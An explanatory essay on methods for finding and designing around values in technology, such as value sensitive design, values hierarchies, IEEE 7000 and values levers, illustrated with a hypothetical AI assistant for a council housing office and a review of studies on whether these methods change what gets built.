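The fast system is far better for these claimants as a group if everyone appeals, even though it makes four times as many mistakes. If nobody appeals, three more people go without the benefit altogether, and the robodebt pilots suggest that many people don't respond to official letters. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies using automated decisions give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules. An agency that wants the benefits of speed also has to fund these safeguards.

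Automation can also remove the need to claim. Automatic enrolment raised participation in British workplace pensions, and a welfare agency could similarly use tax records to find people whose earnings had fallen and offer them support. Using averaged income to decide who gets an offer would be less dangerous than using it to prove a debt, because someone who got an offer by mistake could ignore it.

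When an agency pays people quickly, it will overpay some of them and may later ask for the money back. Governments have a legitimate interest in recovering overpayments, but an agency could agree not to recover them when the claimant reported everything correctly and the agency made the mistake. The agency would then have to weigh the staff time it saved against the money it lost through its errors.

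## How can a design team find the values it has assumed?

Robodebt had a savings target, so anyone who read the budget could see what the government wanted from it. The values in an AI assistant are often harder to find because they are spread over a time limit, a default length, a large "Send" button and the chart a manager checks weekly. Asking the team what it values doesn't help much, because its members will say they care about users, which is probably true but doesn't explain why the time limit is two seconds.

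Researchers have been developing better methods since the 1990s. Most start from the people a product affects or the requirements it must meet, while a few start from ideas a whole profession takes for granted.

### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed value sensitive design, which combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the product affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In the empirical investigation, the team studies people through interviews, surveys or experiments. In the technical investigation, the team examines which values the product's mechanisms support or hinder, and what the team could build instead. The team moves back and forth between the three.

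Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* gives the example of cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The researchers first defined what informed consent requires. People must receive the relevant information, understand it, be capable of deciding, be free from pressure and have a clear chance to refuse. The researchers then used this definition to examine how two leading web browsers had changed between 1995 and 1999. Both had added ways to see and refuse cookies, but by default they still accepted every cookie without notifying the user.

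The team then altered a browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, and users could click on one to learn more. Early versions were hard to use. The researchers realised that people who face too many requests for consent start to accept or refuse them by habit, so they added "minimal distraction" to their definition. They found that the value they had started with needed some convenience to work, even though the two had seemed opposed.

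A team can find out whom a product affects by listing its direct stakeholders, who use it, and its indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. In one project, researchers gave people in an office a large screen showing a live view of the plaza outside, to see whether it would do them as much good as a window. The researchers realised early on that people crossing the plaza would appear on the screen without knowing it, so they surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, which the researchers would not have learned by asking office workers whether they enjoyed the view.

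Almost everyone is an indirect stakeholder in something, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people the product affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. For the housing assistant, that would certainly include tenants facing eviction. It might also include the advice charity they call when they can't understand a letter.

Interviews work better when they deal with particular situations, because people find it hard to describe their values in general. An interviewer can ask whether it is all right for the assistant to do something, and then ask why. In one example, an older person objects to a home camera that lets relatives check on them. Their reason is that they don't mind their family knowing that they have visitors, but they don't want the family to know who the visitors are. A designer who stopped at the first answer might have scrapped the camera without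 learning that a signal that someone had visited would be enough.

### Imagining the product in wide use

A design team can write a value scenario, a short story about what happens when many people use a product for years, including its effects on people who never chose it. A demonstration usually shows one person using the product once. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) reprints a scenario about an imaginary app that lets parents secretly read their children's messages. A father is appalled at first, but a colleague tells him that any parent who doesn't use such an app is irresponsible. He installs it, learns private things about his son's best friend, and loses his son's trust when the boy finds out. The story shows that the app could change what people expect of a good parent, which a list of features wouldn't show.

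A scenario for the housing office might begin two years after the launch. The council has cut several posts because officers now answer letters faster, and each remaining officer handles twice as many letters. Tenants have noticed that they get a standard reply and have started using AI to write longer letters. A woman who writes by hand about mould gets the same polite answer three times. The team can't know that any of this will happen, but it can ask now whether the council plans to cut posts.

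People outside the team can write scenarios too. Researchers in one project asked homeless young people for stories about how a mobile phone could keep them safe. One young man replied that it might not, because someone who called the police about a crime could get beaten up later for informing. Designers who had never lived on the street could easily have missed that risk.

### Choosing between features

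Once a team knows what people think of its ideas, it can use a method called value dams and flows. The team first removes value dams, which are features that even a small share of people strongly object to. It then favours value flows, which are the remaining features that many people like. In one study, patients with implanted heart devices saw mock-ups of ways to keep the devices secure, including a password printed on a bracelet or tattooed on the skin. A patient may not want a tattoo even though it can't get lost or run out of power.

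According to Friedman and colleagues, projects have treated a feature as a dam when roughly 7–10% of people object, although nobody has established the right threshold. Suppose the housing assistant's supplier shows four features to 100 tenants and 20 officers.

| Feature | Tenants who strongly object | Officers who strongly object | Tenants who like it | Officers who like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
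| Automatic acknowledgement on the same day | 2% | 0% | 81% | 90% |
| Refusals that go out without an officer reading them | 34% | 15% | 9% | 55% |
| The tenant's letter beside the draft | 1% | 5% | 72% | 65% |
| A typed reason for every letter | 3% | 30% | 40% | 10% |

The unread refusals are clearly a dam, although most officers like them. The typed reason is harder to judge because three tenants and six officers object. That is nine of 120 people, or 7.5%, which makes the feature a dam if the threshold is 7% but not if it is 10%. Counting each group separately seems fairer, because otherwise tenants could outvote the officers who would do all the typing. The team should choose its threshold and its way of counting before it sees the answers. It could also change the feature to ask for a typed reason only when an officer refuses something.

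This method is good at finding values that people disagree about, but less likely to find one that everybody shares, because few people will strongly object to something like a faster reply. Value sensitive design can miss efficiency for another reason. Friedman, Kahn and Borning list 13 values that often matter in computer systems, including privacy, trust, courtesy and calmness, but not efficiency, speed or convenience. The 2017 survey treats efficiency as one of the "traditional criteria" for judging a system, alongside reliability and correctness. A team could therefore use the method carefully, and study how speed affects privacy, without asking what the speed is for.

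In value source analysis, another of the survey's methods, the team separately lists the values the project officially supports, those its designers hold and those of the people it affects. On UrbanSim, a computer simulation for city planners, the designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat economic development fairly too, so the team regularly reviewed whether it was doing so. The lists can also expose a technical shortcut. Simulating car journeys requires less geographical detail than simulating walks, so a team that cared only about saving computing time might have left out pedestrians. UrbanSim's designers wanted to treat different kinds of transport fairly, which gave them a reason to add the detail.

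If the housing supplier made these lists, "fast replies" would probably appear on all three. The supplier should then check whether the phrase means the same thing on each list.

### Working down from a value

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's values hierarchy is a diagram with three levels. The top level contains values, which are too general to build from. The middle level contains norms, which describe what it takes to respect or pursue a value in a particular setting. The bottom level contains design requirements, which engineers can build and test.

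Suppose the housing office wants its tenants to be heard. The team could work downwards like this:

- Value: tenants are heard.
- Norm: no refusal goes out unread.
- Design requirement: before an officer can send a refusal, the screen shows the tenant's own words beside the draft.

Both steps are translations rather than logical deductions, as IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a farm technology project, points out. Someone else might think that being heard requires a phone call or a right of appeal. The team therefore has to ask at each step whether the lower item is a suitable and sufficient response to the higher one.

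That may not be enough here, since an officer can look at a letter without reading it. The team could also require the officer to highlight the part of the letter that the refusal answers. If the office sends 80 refusals a month and highlighting takes 20 seconds, this would take about 27 minutes of staff time a month. The office can then argue about whether being heard is worth 27 minutes, which is much easier than arguing about whether it values tenants.

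Delft Design for Values (2018), a university institute's website, gives chicken housing as another of van de Poel's examples. European law requires at least 15 centimetres of perch for each laying hen. A builder who has only that number might see it as an expense to reduce, but someone with the whole hierarchy can trace it to a norm that hens should be able to perch, and from there to animal welfare. Pitt was right that an engineering drawing doesn't show which of its numbers express a value, but a team can record that beside the drawing.

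Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes a session on applying the method to the city's principles for using data. It suggests that a smaller group can draw the hierarchy if it records its reasoning, since bringing in representatives of every group takes a lot of work. One participant proposed keeping the hierarchy online so that more people could add to it over time.

### Working up from a two-second target

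A team that already has a requirement can work back from it to the values behind it. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) recommends asking "for the sake of what" the designers are pursuing the requirement. The supplier could ask this about its target of producing a draft within two seconds, and then about each answer.

| What is this for? | Answer |
|---|---|
| A draft appears within two seconds | Officers don't have to sit and wait |
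| Officers don't have to sit and wait | They can answer more letters |
| They can answer more letters | Tenants wait less than three weeks for a reply |
| Tenants wait less than three weeks for a reply | People with a leak or an eviction notice get help in time |

The team can check whether each answer is true, even if it sounds sensible. The supplier's slower setting takes ten seconds longer per draft but gets 15 more in every 100 right. Over 1,000 letters a month, the faster setting saves officers just under three hours of waiting but produces 150 more faulty drafts, which take 25 hours to correct at ten minutes each. Meeting the target leaves officers with about 22 fewer hours a month, although it was supposed to let them answer more letters.

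The last row is also doubtful, because a quicker reply to a tenant who has already reported a leak doesn't repair the ceiling. Whoever set the target assumed that the officer's wait was the one that mattered, perhaps because the software could measure no other.

Speed can mean at least three things here: the seconds before a draft appears, the days before a tenant gets a reply, or the days before somebody solves the tenant's problem. Van de Poel makes a similar point about privacy, which can mean keeping information secret, letting people control who gets it, or sharing it only where appropriate. Each meaning leads to a different health app. An app designed for secrecy, for example, would collect as little data as possible, while one designed for control would need settings for choosing who sees what.

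He also suggests that designers can sometimes resolve a conflict between values by specifying one of them differently, so that their requirements are compatible. If the housing office defines speed as the number of days until the problem is solved, an extra ten seconds for a more accurate draft hardly matters, and most of the conflict between speed and accuracy disappears. The office might then decide to spend its money on a better system for booking plumbers.

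Working upwards can mislead a team because people are good at inventing reasons. A respectable value at the top of the diagram shows how somebody could justify the requirement, but not that anyone had that value in mind. If the team copied its target from an older product, the true answer to the first question is "because the old one had it". The team should write down the real reason, since a target that nobody can explain is a good candidate for removal.

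### When the assistant changes after release

A product can also stop serving a value while still meeting every requirement. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, argue that this is a particular danger with machine learning. They imagine a tax office that trains a system to choose which returns to inspect more closely. To keep it fair, the designers leave out ethnicity and then postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The system may still learn a biased pattern from past inspectors' decisions or from its own results, and the designers may not be able to see it by looking at the system.

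One of three proposed changes to value sensitive design is to use principles written for AI as the norms that link values to design requirements. These principles include releasing a system in small steps and giving explanations that suit the person who receives them. Another change is to distinguish values that designers should promote as far as they can from values that every version of the design must respect as limits.

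This distinction is useful for the housing assistant because, under the supplier's scoring formula, enough speed could make up for almost any loss of quality. If the office treats being heard as a value to respect, the supplier must reject every version that lets refusals go out unread before comparing scores. For values to promote, Umbrello and van de Poel suggest starting with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are rather broad for choosing between two versions of a screen.

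Their third change turns van de Poel's earlier call for monitoring into a cycle. The team analyses the setting, identifies values, turns them into requirements and tests prototypes, then starts again whenever something unexpected happens in use. They illustrate this with a German app from April 2020 that collected health data from phones and smartwatches to track the spread of COVID-19. The emergency was a reason to release it immediately, but they recommend increasingly large trials, as with a new drug, because technical tests can't show how people will behave. Dutch experts had warned that a tracing app might make people feel safe and keep less distance, which would spread the disease.

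The housing assistant could change even if its language model, like many others, doesn't learn from each conversation. The company that supplies the underlying model may shorten its thinking time, as OpenAI did in January 2026. The supplier may retrain the assistant on letters that officers have sent, including those they never read. Officers change too. Suppose they spend a median of 90 seconds on a refusal in the first month and 8 seconds a year later. The screen still shows the tenant's words, so the software meets its requirement, but officers are probably no longer following the norm behind it. The office has to measure reading time to notice this, and make someone responsible for acting on the result.

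### A standard procedure with records

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, spent about five years turning ideas like these into a procedure. It published the procedure as IEEE 7000 in 2021, and ISO adopted it the following year. Value-based engineering, an approach associated with the information systems researcher Sarah Spiekermann, applies the standard in three stages.

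| Stage | What the team does | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and context exploration | Describes how the system will work, whom it affects and how much control the team has over outside partners | A concept of operations |
| Value exploration | Looks for good and bad effects from several moral perspectives, groups them by value and ranks the groups | A value register |
| Ethically aligned design | Turns the most important values into "ethical value requirements", then works out what could go wrong and how to prevent it | Requirements that anyone can trace back to a value |

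During the first stage, the housing supplier would notice that it doesn't control the model its assistant runs on. It can't promise the council a fixed level of accuracy unless its contract with the model's developer forbids unannounced changes.

In the second stage, the team asks about benefits and harms, as a utilitarian would. It also asks how long-term use of the product might affect people's character and whether the product conflicts with any duties. Someone who considers only benefits and harms might conclude that the assistant saves time but leads to some mistakes. Asking about character could lead the team to wonder whether officers will become less attentive, and asking about duties might remind it that a public official should consider a person's case before refusing it. Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, argue for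 using several theories because each encourages people to see a technology differently.

The requirements in the third stage can concern the organisation as well as the software. To make sure an officer considers each tenant's case, the supplier could show the tenant's letter on the screen, and the office could stop ranking its officers by letters per hour, which may matter more. For a low-risk product, the team lists the main threats to each requirement, such as an officer clicking through refusals on a busy afternoon. A high-risk product needs a more detailed assessment.

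The records are useful once people have forgotten the discussion. An engineer who wants to remove a screen to save four seconds can look up why it is there, and whoever approves the change has to admit what the office is giving up. Value-based engineering also calls for senior managers to endorse the values personally and to be willing to abandon an investment if they can't resolve an ethical problem. A values hierarchy has no such step, because a team drawing up requirements has usually already decided to build something.

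The city of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would use value-based engineering to improve its online portal for residents. A training company has used the process to assess new business software, and a European research project has applied it to meat and seafood grown from cells. These examples show how widely people think the process applies, but not how much it changed the results.

### Moments that start a discussion

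A small team may not have time for a formal process. Katie Shilton, who studies ethics in technology design, looked instead for ordinary parts of engineering work that lead people to talk about values. In *Finding Values Levers*, she calls these "values levers" and defines them as "practices that open new conversations about social values" and help a team agree to treat those values as design criteria.

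Between 2007 and 2010, Shilton worked with about 20 computer scientists and statisticians at a Los Angeles laboratory who were designing ways to collect data with mobile phones. *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (Shilton, 2011) describes practices, which it calls levers, that can bring values into design discussions. They include testing a product on the team itself, working with people from other disciplines, designing around constraints, asking users for feedback and meeting an institution's ethical rules. Some were already part of the laboratory's work, while others had to be introduced.

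Internal testing might work because engineers who carry a tracking phone for a week see their own homes and evenings in the data. The housing supplier could similarly have its engineers write to their own landlords or councils about real problems and read the assistant's replies. An engineer who has waited for a boiler repair will probably notice an evasive letter faster than someone checking its grammar.

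User feedback can mislead a team if the prototype hides the important part of the product. Shilton and Anderson, in *Blended, not Bossy*, recall showing Los Angeles cyclists a prototype of an app that recorded their routes. Few cyclists mentioned privacy, and some developers concluded that cyclists didn't care about it. But the prototype showed only the screens. It didn't show that the app would store records of where people lived and worked, or that somebody could steal or sell those records. Likewise, officers will be impressed by a draft that appears in two seconds, but they can't object to mistakes that the demonstration doesn't include.

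Shilton has also worked as a "values advocate", an outsider who joins a technical team to raise these questions. On a project to redesign how data travels across the internet, Shilton first read the team's publications and funding documents to see which values appeared in them. Security and privacy came up often, but without definitions. Any team can do this in an afternoon by searching its plans for "fast", "easy", "seamless" and "saves time", and noting whether it is clear whose time is meant.

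An advocate can draw on philosophy and law that engineers may not know, and can ask naive questions about things the team no longer notices. Shilton and Anderson admit that an advocate is expensive and can seem bossy or confuse their own values with other people's. The levers are cheaper, but they work only if somebody takes the opportunity to discuss values, and a team can test its own product for months and talk only about bugs.

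### Questioning the field's own metaphors

Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, describe value sensitive design as working "top-down", from intended ethical effects to technical specifications. That works best when people know what they intend. Shilton and Anderson, drawing on Phoebe Sengers and colleagues, explain that when developers and users share an assumption, they never come into conflict over it, so nobody examines it. Speed is often a shared assumption, because officers and managers want it and most tenants would say they do too.

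Sengers and colleagues built on the work of Philip Agre, who trained as an AI researcher at MIT in the 1980s. Most AI researchers then described intelligent action as making a plan and carrying it out. Agre thought this was a poor description of everyday activities such as making breakfast, in which people mostly respond to what is in front of them. When a program built on planning failed, researchers tended to look for a better planner, because they understood the problem in terms of planning. Agre and David Chapman instead wrote a program that played an arcade game by reacting to its surroundings from moment to moment.

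In 1997 Agre used the name "critical technical practice" for building things while questioning the ideas behind them. Sengers and colleagues developed it into reflective design in 2005. They describe Agre's method as identifying a field's central metaphors, noticing what those metaphors leave out, making the neglected part central and building a technology around it. They also want technology to help users reflect on their own lives and question how the technology works.

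A team examining its metaphors could start with "friction." In an engine, friction mostly wastes energy, so designers who apply the word to a person's effort are inclined to remove that effort. But people also rely on friction to walk and to stop a car. In the housing office, the effort that looks like friction includes deciding what to tell a tenant and having second thoughts about a refusal. "Assistant" is also a metaphor. An assistant works for whoever gives the instructions, here the officer. If the designers thought of the product as an interpreter, they might ask how it should serve the tenant as well as the officer.

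The supplier could then build a rough alternative that prioritizes conversation over letters. Each morning, the program would read the new letters and suggest five tenants for the officer to phone. This might be a worse product, since calls take time and some tenants prefer to have things in writing, but trying it for a week would remind the team that drafting letters was only one way to help.

Critical methods are harder to schedule than a survey, and they give no rule for when to stop. A team could also spend so long on metaphors that tenants wait longer for any improvement. But Shilton, in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, traces 30 years of research on values in design back to critiques from other disciplines, so the more practical methods developed partly from this kind of questioning.

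### Questions for a claim that something is faster or easier

A team that has only an hour can still borrow from all these methods. Suppose someone proposes that officers should be able to approve ten drafts with one click, because it would be faster. The others could ask:

1. Who saves the time, and does anybody else have to do more work as a result?
2. Which wait gets shorter: the wait for a draft, for a reply or for a repair?
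3. What is the saved time for, and will people really be able to use it that way?
4. What else was happening during the step that we want to remove, such as an officer noticing a mistake?
5. Who might strongly object, and have we shown them the errors as well as the speed?
6. Is there anything, such as reading a refusal before it goes out, that we wouldn't give up for any saving?
7. What result after release would make us restore the old step, and who will be checking for it?

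## Do these methods change what gets built?

A team could answer all seven questions thoughtfully and still release the one-click approval button. To learn whether a method changes products, researchers would have to compare what teams build with and without it, and then see what happens to the people affected. Most studies examine only the ideas people write down in a classroom or workshop.

### Ideas on paper

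In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) asked 71 master's students in information systems to plan either an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or a service for seeing doctors online. The students first made a product roadmap, a plan of features to add over time, based on new technology, competitors and users' needs. After six hours of ethics teaching, they considered the same product again using the questions from value-based engineering about benefits and harms, character, and duty.

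The roadmaps contained an average of 5.4 ideas that involved a value, and none of them mentioned a possible harm. The ethical questions added 17.8 new value ideas and 10 possible harms. Bednar and Spiekermann counted each student's idea only the first time it appeared, so repeating ideas from the roadmap didn't raise the second total. They also sorted all the value ideas by kind, this time including repeats.

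| Kind of value | Product roadmap (291 ideas) | Ethical questions (1,264 ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, such as ease of use | 61.9% | 4.7% |
| Economic, such as efficiency | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Individual, such as free time | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Social, such as human contact | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Environmental | 0% | 1.1% |

The remaining ideas were of more than one kind. Economic values kept nearly the same share, so students who thought about ethics still thought about efficiency, but they also considered many more things that it might affect.

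Their ideas also became less predictable. Bednar and Spiekermann calculated each student's originality like this:

originality = 1 − average share of participants who had the same idea

The average score was 0.30 for the roadmaps, which means about 70% of participants had a typical idea. With the ethical questions, the average score was 0.60, so about 40% did.

The contrast between no harms and ten is less impressive than it looks, because students were asked for harms in the second exercise but not in the roadmap. They had also all made the roadmap first, so they had already spent time thinking about the product. A group that had to answer "What could go wrong, and for whom?" without any philosophy would have been a useful comparison. If that group had done as well, a company could skip the six hours of teaching.

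Moral theory also doesn't necessarily lead people to question efficiency. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* analyses the same students' answers and reports that efficiency came up again, now as a personal maxim, when students wrote down principles they would want everyone to follow. The paper warns that people can mistake profit or growth for a moral principle because companies already treat it as one. The question about character produced fewer familiar answers. One concern was that a child who always has a digital companion might become less brave.

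### When designers use AI to design AI

Working designers have less time than these students, and many now develop their ideas with a chatbot. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) gave 18 designers 20 minutes to sketch an AI product that would help designers in their work. Each designer chose one value from a list of ten and used an AI tool they already knew, such as ChatGPT. The researchers took notes as the designers thought aloud, then interviewed them.

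Efficiency was the most popular choice. The researchers think that AI tools, which favour efficiency by default, had already narrowed what the designers could imagine. That is possible, but the designers picked their value before asking the AI for ideas, and efficiency is a natural choice for a workplace product. One designer said they picked it because of rushed deadlines and badly allocated resources at their studio, which would be a good reason with or without AI.

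What happened next is better evidence of the tools' influence. Designers who had chosen efficiency soon got suggestions that seemed to fit, and began sketching. Those who had chosen creativity, sustainability, autonomy or growth more often had to reword their requests or reject the answers. Thirteen of the 18 designers deferred to the AI early on because it seemed to know what AI could do. One later realised they had let one AI define what another could be. Another, working on creativity, said, "I couldn't tell where my own values ended and ChatGPT's began."

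Some sketches didn't serve the value written on them. One product meant to support autonomy checked whether designs met a standard but gave users no visible way to overrule it. The designer may have run out of time. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues had no comparison group working without AI. Each designer also worked alone, with no employer's goals to meet, so the study lacked the pressures of an ordinary project. The study is good evidence that designers can suspect an AI tool of steering them, but it can't show how much the tool changed their designs.

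Sixteen of the designers had trouble turning their value into specific features. They found it easier to notice when a suggestion was wrong. One designer, for example, felt that the AI was offering users only the appearance of choice. A method that starts from possible harms might therefore suit designers better than one that asks them to describe an ideal product.

### A toolkit that designers praised

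*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that members of the same research group built around this idea. It combines eight things AI can do, such as detect, forecast and generate, with 24 cards about values and harms. Fourteen cards cover values a product might promote and ten cover values it should protect, a division inspired by Umbrello and van de Poel. A designer considering a particular use of AI can put a value beside a harm, so that the conflict between them is hard to ignore.

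Thirty designers who had worked on AI products watched two videos about the first version of the toolkit and rated it from 1 to 7. They gave it 6.47 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. The main obstacle was convenience. Twenty-six hesitated because the toolkit was on a website separate from the software where they worked with colleagues. Twenty-one questioned its sliders for scoring a design on each value, and one asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6.

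The researchers removed the sliders and moved the toolkit to FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. They also added a map where a team labels each axis with a value, then places its product ideas to compare how they handle the conflict between the two values. They kept the cards static because designers wanted to pause and rearrange them rather than follow automated steps. Making the toolkit easier to access without automating the thinking it requires seems sensible.

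Twelve designers then used the new version of the toolkit in an exercise and discussed it in interviews. The researchers concluded that it encouraged reflection and helped designers anticipate harm. But the high ratings in the survey came from people who had only watched a demonstration, and the researchers did not compare designs made with and without the toolkit in either stage.

Earlier toolkits had similar problems. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues reviewed previous work and found that most ethics toolkits were separate documents, websites or workshop materials. Teams also took up many of them late, after making their main technical decisions, and treated ethics as a compliance check. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024) adds that few toolkits for responsible AI draw explicitly on value sensitive design, although AI developers tend to concentrate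 on economic values.

A better toolkit may not be enough, either. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) notes that researchers in human-computer interaction have mainly responded to ethical problems by designing tools for developers and designers. Such tools make sense if developers lack ideas or information, but help much less if they lack time or authority. A designer at the housing supplier might use the cards and conclude that officers should read every refusal. But if the sales team has already promised the council twice as many letters per hour, the designer needs a manager who will renegotiate the contract.

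### How far projects get

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) examined 219 papers published between 1996 and 2016. In 17 of them, researchers developed a technology using the method's conceptual, empirical and technical investigations together. Of the rest, 106 came from related fields and used none of these investigations, 63 only discussed what particular values meant, 22 worked on individual techniques, and 11 proposed extensions to the method.

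All 17 projects proposed technical features to serve the values they had identified, so the method reached the design stage. But 11 relied on features that already existed, such as encryption for security, which a team might have chosen anyway. Only four reported going back and forth between the investigations, which is how the researchers working on browser cookies had discovered that consent also required minimal distraction. Seven projects recognised that values could conflict, but only one described a structured way to resolve the conflict, called value dams and flows.

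These counts come from academic papers, so they may miss companies that used the method and published nothing, and they cover only what the researchers reported doing. *Values in Design Methodologies for AI* looked instead at whether value sensitive design had become part of the methodologies practitioners use, and found that it had only to a limited extent, with some recent progress.

Even a finished product can serve a different value from the one its designers intended. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a paper about algorithms that assign students to schools, mentions One Laptop Per Child, a project to give children in poorer countries cheap computers. The laptops were supposed to encourage productive uses but encouraged consumption instead. The paper also describes systems that define a value differently from the people who use them. The housing assistant would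 do this if it counted tenants as heard whenever their letters appeared on a screen.

A stronger test would be to give the same brief to, say, 40 teams, randomly assign half to use the method, and follow their products for a year. This would be expensive because each team could supply only one result.

### Written values for coding agents

Researchers can come closer to that test with AI, because they can start the same agent on the same job many times. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrite and test a program to make it better at a task. The six tasks included packing circles into a square, matching product records and playing the puzzle game 2048. Each agent worked through 15 sessions of up to half an hour, keeping its code and notes between sessions but no memory of earlier conversations.

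At the start of every session, the agent read a file with an instruction to choose the change that would most advance its values. Four versions of the file contained statements of about 135 words, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. Two more versions served as controls. One had a single sentence stating that the agent had no inherent values. The other was a placebo, a passage about as long as the value statements that described pleasures such as birdsong and the smell of rain, used to test whether extra text alone made a difference. The researchers ran each version ten times on each task, for 360 runs in all, with the same model, time limits and starting code. They then scored the final programs on problems the agents had not seen.

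They compared the scores using a measure called Cliff's delta:

delta = share of pairs in which the run with the statement wins − share in which it loses

Each pair has one run with the statement and one from the control without values. If there are no ties, a delta of +0.38 means the run with the statement wins 69% of pairs and loses 31%.

| Statement | What it encouraged | Delta over all six tasks |
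|---|---|---|
| Openness | Bold changes and new approaches | +0.38 |
| Enhancement | Beating the existing record | +0.08 |
| Placebo | Nothing to do with the task | −0.06 |
| Transcendence | Code others can follow, and a fair share of computing | −0.16 |
| Conservation | Small, well-tested steps | −0.27 |

The results for enhancement and the placebo could easily be due to chance. The placebo runs scored significantly worse on 2048, but with six tasks, at least one such result would occur about a quarter of the time even if irrelevant text had no effect.

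The statements also changed the programs. On every task, agents told to value openness wrote longer and more complex code on average than agents given no values, while those told to value conservation wrote shorter code. One task, from a programming contest, was to draw a boundary around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. All ten conservation programs searched column by column. The ten openness programs each used one of two other approaches, and all of them outscored every conservation program. However, AI reviewers judged the openness programs harder to maintain on average, both on this task and in circle packing, so someone who has to repair the code later might reasonably prefer a lower-scoring program.

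A statement of values seems to affect the results only when the task leaves agents some freedom and the model is capable of using it. No statement made a significant difference when agents searched for formulas to fit scientific data. In the game 2048, average scores differed much less when agents could only adjust a fixed program than when they could rewrite it. Openness lost its advantage over conservation when the researchers switched to Claude Haiku, a cheaper model.

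The researchers also had an AI agent read selected papers on AI and write a statement of values from what it learned. One of the statement's principles was "Prefer efficiency over brute force", as Birhane and colleagues' audit of research papers might lead us to expect. The researchers tried the statement in two tasks and detected no improvement over using no values.

When agents could edit their own values on the fish task, the differences between statements shrank to about a third of their original size. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the values. The result only partly supports this, because editing weakened the best statement but improved the worst one.

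The experiment is good evidence that a written statement can affect what an agent builds. It is weaker evidence about the effect of values themselves, because the openness statement explicitly recommended rewrites and different algorithms, which made it practical advice as well as a value. Rephrasing that statement in terms of rules, outcomes or character lowered the scores. The scores also didn't cover everything in the statements. Agents told to value transcendence were supposed to write code that people could follow, but they earned no points for it.

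These agents reread their values before every change and were instructed to act on them, whereas a company may write its principles once and put them on a website. The housing supplier could copy the agents' routine by requiring every proposed change to cite an entry in its value register, though people might not take this as seriously as the agents did.

### Criticisms of value sensitive design

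In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that value sensitive design gives designers no way to decide which values *ought* to count. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) quotes the complaint that designers can't use the method to distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". Suppose 90 of 100 tenants want a reply the same day and three want a person to consider their appeal. A survey records both as things tenants want, although the three may have the stronger moral claim. Looking for strong objections helps a little, but people can feel strongly about trivial things.

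The method's founders reply that it is compatible with any ethical theory, and that the people involved can decide what makes a value moral. This makes the method flexible, but it leaves that decision to the design team. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* therefore adds virtue ethics, while Bednar and Spiekermann combine three theories. Neither solution will settle every dispute, and the students who turned efficiency into a maxim restated an existing preference in the terms of a new theory. Still, requiring a team to state its principle gives other people something to argue with, which they don't get from a report that 90% of tenants agreed.

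The method can also leave the business aim unchanged. The students who planned a courier app thought about the couriers' safety, free time and contact with other people. But the company the exercise was based on had drawn criticism for its low hourly wages. Bednar and Spiekermann see this as a reason to design a better platform, yet a team could improve every screen of the app without raising anyone's pay. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues note that designers often join an AI project after others have decided its purpose.

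One reply is that a team using the method can still question the purpose if it starts early enough. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues want organisations to give designers a say in which problems to solve, and value-based engineering calls for managers to be willing to cancel a project. Another reply is that ethics can be good for business. The students' ethical questions produced 173 economic ideas, compared with 44 from the roadmaps. That may persuade a company to try the method, but if profit remains the test, the team will have no argument for paying couriers properly when doing so costs more than it earns.

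A third criticism is that teams make a value judgement before their first interview, when they decide which stakeholders to invite. Only three of the 17 projects that Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed described a specific or repeatable way of identifying the people affected. Many considered only broad groups, which can hide the people with the most to lose. "Tenants", for example, includes both someone asking about bin collections and someone about to be evicted.

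Northeastern University's *Three Modes of Investigation* recommends including representatives of the key groups and a range of perspectives, partly to make the process legitimate and partly so that designers don't mistake their own view for the only one. This helps, but someone still has to decide which groups are key. Asking better questions can also help. Bednar and Spiekermann's students mentioned about two groups in their roadmaps and five more when they considered ethics. But they hardly ever mentioned the natural environment, which designers can't consult directly.

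No procedure can make the choice of stakeholders neutral, but a team can let other people challenge it. Before the first interview, the housing office could publish its list, with its reasons for leaving anyone out, and ask the advice charity who is missing.

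## What happens when designers slow people down on purpose?

After examining its assumptions, a design team may decide that its product should sometimes be slower. The housing office could ask officers to decide on a tenant's appeal before they see the assistant's draft. The officers would spend longer on each appeal, and they might make better decisions or just get annoyed. Designers have experimented with slowness for about 25 years, and in 2026 several research teams tested it on people working with AI.

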